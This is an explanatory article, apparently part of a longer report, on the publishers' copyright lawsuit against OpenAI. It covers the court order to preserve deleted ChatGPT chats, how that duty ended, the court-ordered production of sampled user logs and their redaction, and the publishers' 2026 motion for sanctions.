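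### Judge Stein upholds the order

Stein heard OpenAI's objection on 26 June and denied it the same day. His written order, which MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025) quoted, refers to the reasons he gave in court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that one of his reasons was the "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

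"Permissible" is a low standard, but it fits here because a district judge sets aside this kind of ruling by a magistrate judge only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Stein didn't have to find that infringing users deleted more of their chats, and Bloomberg Law's report doesn't suggest that he made that finding.

### Which accounts the order covered

The text of the 13 May order did not exempt any product. At the hearing on 27 May, Wang made clear that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. The table is based on OpenAI's explanation for users, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

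| Account | Did OpenAI have to keep data it would otherwise delete? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, including temporary chats |
| ChatGPT Team, now called Business | Yes |
| API without zero data retention | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI stored nothing it could preserve |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI mentioned only Free, Plus, Pro and the API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. It added Team in its public explanation two days later. The order therefore covered a small company using Team but not a large one using Enterprise.

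OpenAI objected strongly to including the API in the order. API customers couldn't delete individual logs, which OpenAI removed after 30 days, so nobody could have deleted them to hide evidence. Wang still kept the API under the order, which meant it covered people who had never opened ChatGPT. If someone typed a question into a legal research service built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI had to keep that question too, unless the service had a zero data retention agreement.

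OpenAI described the preserved data as text prompts and outputs. It didn't mention uploaded files or saved memories, so the order may not have affected their deletion. If a user had uploaded a letter from her clinic and deleted it in June, OpenAI might still have been able to erase the letter, but it had to keep any passage that ChatGPT quoted in its reply.

### Where OpenAI kept the preserved chats

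OpenAI put the data in a separate, secure system under legal hold. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI audited that team's access. The company said the order didn't change its training policies, so the hold gave it no new permission to train on deleted chats.

Users couldn't see or restore the preserved copies, so deleting a chat in June 2025 looked the same to them as deleting one in January. ChatGPT's memory shouldn't have used the copies either, since personalising replies isn't a legal obligation.

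These restrictions reduced the risk to users, but the chats still existed, so a hacker might steal them or a later court order might require OpenAI to disclose them. Users also had to trust OpenAI's account of who had access, as they do with its ordinary logs.

### How the duty ended

OpenAI and the publishers negotiated an end to the order, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. The federal court in Manhattan, the Southern District of New York (S.D.N.Y.), published it as *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The agreement ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new data, effective 26 September.

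Under the agreement, OpenAI must still keep the data it had already segregated, except for requests that users sent from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The exception depends on the user's location, not nationality, so OpenAI has to keep requests that a German tourist sent from New York in June 2025, but it may delete those that an American student sent from Berlin. Since the exception applies to each request, OpenAI might have to keep only the later part of a conversation that someone began in Berlin and continued in New York.

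OpenAI agreed to keep preserving new logs after the end date from accounts associated with about 90 web domains listed by the publishers. This applies wherever the users are, even if the European exception would otherwise cover them. Most of the domains appear to belong to small news sites, but the list also includes the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the social network Parler. The agreement doesn't include a reason for choosing these domains. The publishers may suspect that some of the sites used ChatGPT to rewrite the publishers' articles, but being listed doesn't prove that a site did so.

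The agreement also leaves OpenAI's ordinary duty to preserve evidence unchanged, and both sides kept the right to ask the court for more. The agreement sets no date on which OpenAI may delete the remaining data.

### Why OpenAI speaks of April to September

In an update on 22 October 2025, OpenAI said it would securely store "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The general duty ended in September. The April start date needs more explanation, because Wang didn't issue the order until 13 May.

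OpenAI had a 30-day limit for erasing deleted chats, so one that a user deleted on 13 April could still have been on its systems on 13 May, when the company had to stop erasing them. This alone would explain why some of the data dates from April.

OpenAI's draft sampling plan suggests a second explanation. It had a searchable store of the last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations, separate from its main archive. Wang's order of 29 May mentioned "30-day tables", and the draft proposed to sample chats written from 14 April to 14 May. OpenAI may have complied with the preservation order by copying this store and no longer deleting its oldest records. The preserved data would then begin with chats *written* in mid-April, regardless of when users deleted them.

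Another detail in the draft supports this inference. OpenAI planned to draw both samples from the segregated data, including the sample without deleted or temporary chats, so that data must have contained chats that users had not deleted. If so, "deleted chats" is too narrow a description of what OpenAI set aside.

### Four deletion dates

The table shows how these rules apply to two hypothetical people with personal accounts, one in the United States and one in Germany, who delete each chat on the day they write it. It leaves out OpenAI's usual exceptions for security and de-identified copies.

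| Deleted in 2025 | Normal deadline for erasure | User in the United States | User in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 1 May | Erased before the order | Erased before the order |
| 20 April | 20 May | Probably preserved, and probably still stored | Probably preserved until the autumn, after which OpenAI could erase it |
| 10 September | 10 October | Probably preserved, and probably still stored | Probably preserved briefly, after which OpenAI could erase it |
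| 1 October | 31 October | Erased on the normal schedule | Erased on the normal schedule |

The answers are most certain for chats deleted on 1 April. Their 30-day deletion window closed twelve days before the order, and Wang required OpenAI to keep data only from the date of the order. OpenAI had told the court that it couldn't recover chats it had already erased.

For 20 April, we can say only "probably" because 30 days is the maximum time OpenAI takes to erase a deleted chat. It might have erased the chat on 5 May, leaving nothing to preserve. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers also alleged that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). If they are right, some chats that the order covered may be gone.

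It is less clear whether OpenAI still has the chat of 10 September, which the user deleted only 16 days before the duty ended on 26 September. If OpenAI moved chats into the segregated system only at the end of their 30 days, it may never have moved this one. If it copied chats as users wrote them, it already had a copy of this one, which the agreement requires it to keep. The draft sampling plan makes it more likely that OpenAI copied chats as users wrote them.

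The same uncertainty affects older chats that users deleted after the order ended. Suppose the American user wrote about an illness in July 2025 and deleted the chat on 1 October. OpenAI should have erased the ordinary copy by 31 October. But if it had copied the chat into the segregated system in July, it must keep that second copy under the agreement. OpenAI doesn't address this case in its explanation for users.

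The German user is in a better position, because OpenAI has said it no longer has to keep conversations from Europe. However, it didn't announce when it would erase those it had already preserved. He could send a written erasure request and ask whether OpenAI still has the chats he deleted between April and September 2025.

The order never applied to the Leeds woman's chat about her diagnosis, because she wrote it in March 2026, more than five months after the general duty ended. If she had asked ChatGPT about her symptoms in the summer of 2025 and then deleted the conversation, OpenAI would have had to keep it at first. The agreement would later have let the company erase it because she wrote from the United Kingdom.

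## ChatGPT logs as evidence after the order ended

The publishers kept seeking ChatGPT conversations after OpenAI's general duty to preserve deleted chats ended in September 2025. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million conversations, and in March 2026 she added another 88 million. OpenAI and the publishers disagreed about how to hide users' identities without making the logs useless as evidence.

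### Where the 20 million conversations came from

National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the 20 million conversations came from the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. They didn't come from the deleted chats that OpenAI had set aside under the preservation order. The publishers had asked for logs from December 2022 to November 2024, and the sample presumably covers the same period, which ended months before the data OpenAI set aside begins.

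The sample therefore contains chats that users had left in their accounts. A 2023 chat about an illness might be in it if the user never got round to deleting it, but should not be if the user deleted it a month later.

The two sides had bargained for months over the number of conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion in May 2025. By July the publishers wanted 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step, but they kept the right to ask for more.

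OpenAI promised to de-identify the sample. In August, its employee Vincent Monaco estimated that this would take one engineer, working on it a fifth of the time, three to four weeks. That is only three or four days of work. OpenAI also expected computing costs, but the amount isn't in the public court papers.

### Search results or the whole sample

In October 2025, OpenAI changed its position and offered to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. The next day, the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

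In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) described a search based on n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words. The software flags any reply that shares a long enough run with a Times article. This would keep most users' chats from the publishers, but it could miss a reply that closely paraphrased an article. The publishers would also have to trust OpenAI's choice of run length and list of articles, because they would have no unflagged chats to check the results against.

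Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce the full sample within a week, or within seven days of finishing de-identification. OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given that a protective order already restricted the use of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025).

OpenAI asked her to reconsider in a letter of 12 November, which Willison (2025) quoted. The company returned to the comparison with Gmail and argued that courts don't let people who sue Google look through the private emails of tens of millions of users. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "a pretext" for withholding evidence.

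In December, Wang refused to reconsider. She pointed out that OpenAI had de-identified all 20 million conversations, which made little sense if it had never meant to produce them all. She wrote that the company had either changed its mind or done the work as a tactic or for some reason it hadn't given, and she thought neither possibility reflected well on it.

OpenAI had meanwhile appealed to Judge Stein. It told him that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant (OpenAI, 2025), which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones in the sample. In an updated brief of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) argued that the scale of the disclosure was "irreconcilable" with the rule of proportionality. It also objected that users had been given no chance to oppose the disclosure.

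Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He agreed with her that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could still be relevant, because OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. To judge that defence, a court may need to know what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT. A set of search hits can't show this or how rare the hits are.

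### The three safeguards

Both judges relied on three protections: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and the protective order.

The reduction protects a single chat better than it protects a frequent user. Suppose OpenAI held 40 billion conversations (an invented figure) and drew 20 million at random. Each chat would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, but a person with 500 chats would have about a 22% chance of having at least one in the sample.

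De-identification reduces the harm if a chat is selected, and the protective order limits what the publishers' lawyers and experts may do with anything they recognise. OpenAI added access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant to the case.

OpenAI objected that Wang should have chosen the less intrusive search it had proposed. Stein replied that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome form of discovery, the stage at which parties exchange evidence. OpenAI relied mainly on a 2010 decision about secretly recorded telephone calls, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker for ChatGPT conversations because users had given them to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them.

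That distinction is reasonable but incomplete. A wiretap records people who don't know anyone is listening, while a ChatGPT user knows that a company receives her messages. But she may not expect a newspaper's lawyers to read them, and she hasn't agreed to that by keeping a chat so she can find it again.

Claude's users face a similar risk. OpenAI complained that both Wang and the Times had relied on Anthropic's willingness, in another lawsuit, to produce five million of its users' conversations regardless of relevance.

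### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal was still pending. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, according to the News Plaintiffs' later sanctions brief (2026).

At a hearing on 15 January, Wang calculated that this came to more than a thousand redactions per conversation across 15.4 million logs. The publishers quote her as calling the result "mind boggling" and the data "unusable". Few conversations could contain that many names, addresses and telephone numbers, so the tool probably removed a lot of harmless text, though it isn't clear what OpenAI counted as one redaction.

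The invented message below shows why too much redaction is a problem in a case about newspaper articles.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm Ruth from Boise and I'm diabetic. Does the New York Times piece on insulin mention Senator Hale? |
| Light redaction | I'm NAME from PLACE and I'm diabetic. Does the New York Times piece on insulin mention Senator Hale? |
| Heavy redaction | I'm NAME from PLACE and I'm diabetic. Does the ORGANISATION piece on insulin mention NAME? |

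Both redacted versions hide Ruth's name and town. The heavy version also hides which newspaper she asked about, so a search for the Times would miss her message. The heavy version still shows that she has diabetes, because a filter designed to find names doesn't remove illnesses.

OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust", and it had some reason for caution because the judges had counted de-identification as one of the main protections for users. OpenAI can correct excessive redaction with a second delivery, but it can't take back a name once someone has read it. Wang wasn't persuaded, since OpenAI had added extra layers of redaction to its tool after months of resisting the request.

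OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, one week before the deadline for collecting facts. The publishers say this version still hid some of their names and web domains. In its own account, OpenAI says only that it complied with the order and de-identified the data.

### Another 88 million conversations

During the redaction dispute, OpenAI had two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. The publishers learned more about them when their lawyers questioned Monaco under oath on 27 and 28 January 2026. Three days later, the publishers asked Wang for the logs.

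The collections came from Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study regurgitation, in which a model reproduces text it was trained on. According to the publishers, the project's staff gathered tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations and built tools to remove personal details from them. The larger collection existed by June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's launch.

OpenAI opposed the request, calling the collections incomplete, unrepresentative and irrelevant. It also argued that it couldn't give them to outsiders without further de-identification. On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce both collections. The order required the two sides to agree on a way "to de-identify such logs and protect any users' privacy", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI litigation. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported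 that all 88 million logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation. That could make them more useful to the publishers than later logs.

The publishers say OpenAI had already de-identified the 78 million conversations, yet Wang's order required de-identification. Both could be right if OpenAI had removed enough identifying information for its own researchers but not enough for opposing lawyers. Users who read "de-identified" in a retention policy therefore can't tell how much identifying information the company removes.

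In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the larger collection had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer it had set up for inspecting training data. The publishers replied that this made no sense after OpenAI had fought so hard against producing it.

The collections show that a conversation can exist in a research dataset as well as in the user's chat history and OpenAI's main archive. OpenAI confirmed this while arguing that the publishers didn't need the logs. It told the court that the copies contained nothing that "was not logged" in the source it had used for the 20 million sample. But some copied chats may no longer be in that source, because users may have deleted them since 2023.

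The public record doesn't show whether a user's later deletion of a chat also removed the copies in the two collections. Neither the sanctions brief nor the quoted part of Wang's order addresses this. It may well not have, because OpenAI's exception for chats it has already de-identified closely fits these collections.

The table follows a hypothetical chat from spring 2023 whose author deletes it in December 2026.

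| Copy | Effect of the deletion |
|---|---|
| Chat history | The chat disappears immediately |
| OpenAI's main archive | OpenAI should erase it within 30 days, unless an exception applies |
| Project Giraffe collections, if OpenAI included the chat | Unknown, but the copy may well remain |
| The 20 million sample, if OpenAI drew the chat | Probably none, because the sample is now evidence |

### A promise to delete and a duty to keep

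OpenAI promises users that it will erase what they delete. As a party to a lawsuit, it also has to keep evidence, including evidence that might help the other side. If a deleted chat contains a copied article, OpenAI can't fully meet both obligations.

OpenAI's promise to users has an exception for legal obligations, so keeping a chat under a court order doesn't necessarily break the promise. The exception helps less before a court has ruled, because OpenAI then has to judge for itself which chats matter, and it may turn out to be wrong whether it keeps a chat or deletes it.

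In January 2025, the publishers proposed that OpenAI search each month's logs for the publishers' content before deleting or compressing the logs. OpenAI could then have erased nearly all deleted chats on schedule and kept only those with matching text. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to preserve only those chats. The search would also have required its software to examine every private chat for newspaper text.

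De-identification is a different compromise, which gives the court the text of a chat without revealing who wrote it. It works reasonably well for chats that users kept, since those users hadn't asked OpenAI to erase anything. For a deleted chat, it only partly fulfills the promise to delete it. Someone who deletes a message about her marriage may want it gone even if no one can connect it to her, and the details that make it useful as evidence may also identify her.

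### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for spoliation and other misconduct. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". These are one side's allegations, and many passages in the public version of the brief are blacked out.

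The publishers allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations on at least 24 occasions, making them impossible to search. They also allege that it deleted billions more, including chats that users had deleted or had written with ChatGPT's history turned off, and nearly all of its API logs.

OpenAI can't recover a deleted chat, but it can decompress an archived one, as it did for the sample of 20 million chats, although this takes time and money. OpenAI maintains that its deletions only followed its longstanding data practices.

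More seriously, the publishers allege that deletions continued after Wang's order of 13 May 2025. They say that more than a million conversations chosen for the sample, about 5%, disappeared before OpenAI delivered it, and that OpenAI substituted others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10%, though the figures they disclose add up to about 9%.

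Even 5% of chats being missing could distort an estimate. Hypothetically, if 0.1% of the surviving chats contained a copied article but 1% of the missing ones did, the true rate would be about 0.145%, or 45% higher than the rate in a sample of surviving chats. The publishers argue that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched news articles from the web, but their expert's figures are blacked out.

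The reason these chats disappeared isn't public. Users may have deleted them in the months between their selection and delivery. If so, deleting a chat removed it from OpenAI's archive even after OpenAI had marked it as evidence, which would reassure users but hurt OpenAI in court.

According to the publishers, Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered how to comply with the May order, found it difficult and took no steps. That can't be true of all the data, since the publishers' October 2025 agreement with OpenAI requires it to keep the chats it had set aside. OpenAI may have complied only by keeping its 30-day tables, the searchable store of recent chats, for longer, which would fit both accounts. The brief mentions that OpenAI later searched "extended" versions of these tables. Extending them would not have saved a chat from 2023 that a user deleted in July 2025, although Wang's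 order covered old chats as well as recent ones. At a hearing in February 2026, she described "how and whether" OpenAI had complied as an ongoing issue.

OpenAI searched the extended tables to compare deleted and retained chats, as Wang had ordered in May 2025. So the comparison took place, but its result is also redacted.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search. In May 2025, Monaco declared that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content and that building one would be very costly. Wang later found that Monaco hadn't been properly prepared the first time he was questioned. When he was questioned again in April 2026, he testified, according to the publishers, that OpenAI could search output logs. OpenAI may answer that searching 88 million prepared conversations is a different task from searching tens of billions of compressed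 ones. The publishers reject such distinctions as "semantic gamesmanship", and OpenAI could at least have mentioned the smaller collections when it described what it could do.

### What the court could do

If a party loses electronic evidence and the loss harms the other side, the federal rules allow the court to take measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the damage. The court may presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, or tell the jury to presume it, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Separate rules allow penalties for disobeying a court order, and the publishers cite decisions in which negligence was enough.

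OpenAI deletes chats at its users' request, and its routine deletion schedule is weak evidence of intent because it would have erased the same chats without a lawsuit. The publishers instead infer intent from OpenAI's statements about searching. Their argument about disobedience seems stronger, since it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample, while letting them use it for limited purposes. They also want a finding that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, a jury instruction to that effect, and their legal costs. Barring OpenAI from using the sample would fit the alleged damage fairly well. The finding goes much further, because the loss of about a million conversations doesn't itself show what was in them.

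OpenAI opposed the motion in mid-August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (MLex, 2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine in a heavily contested case. On its website, OpenAI also accuses the Times of deleting evidence that Times staff used OpenAI's models.

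The New York Daily News' *Newspapers seek sanctions over allegations OpenAI deleted key evidence* described an earlier request by the publishers for sanctions over the replaced logs. Wang put off deciding that request in March 2026. By early December, there was no public sign of a ruling on the July motion. As of 25 November, OpenAI's timeline of the case listed several court decisions from 2026 but none on sanctions, though OpenAI chooses what to include. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the court had also not yet decided whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.
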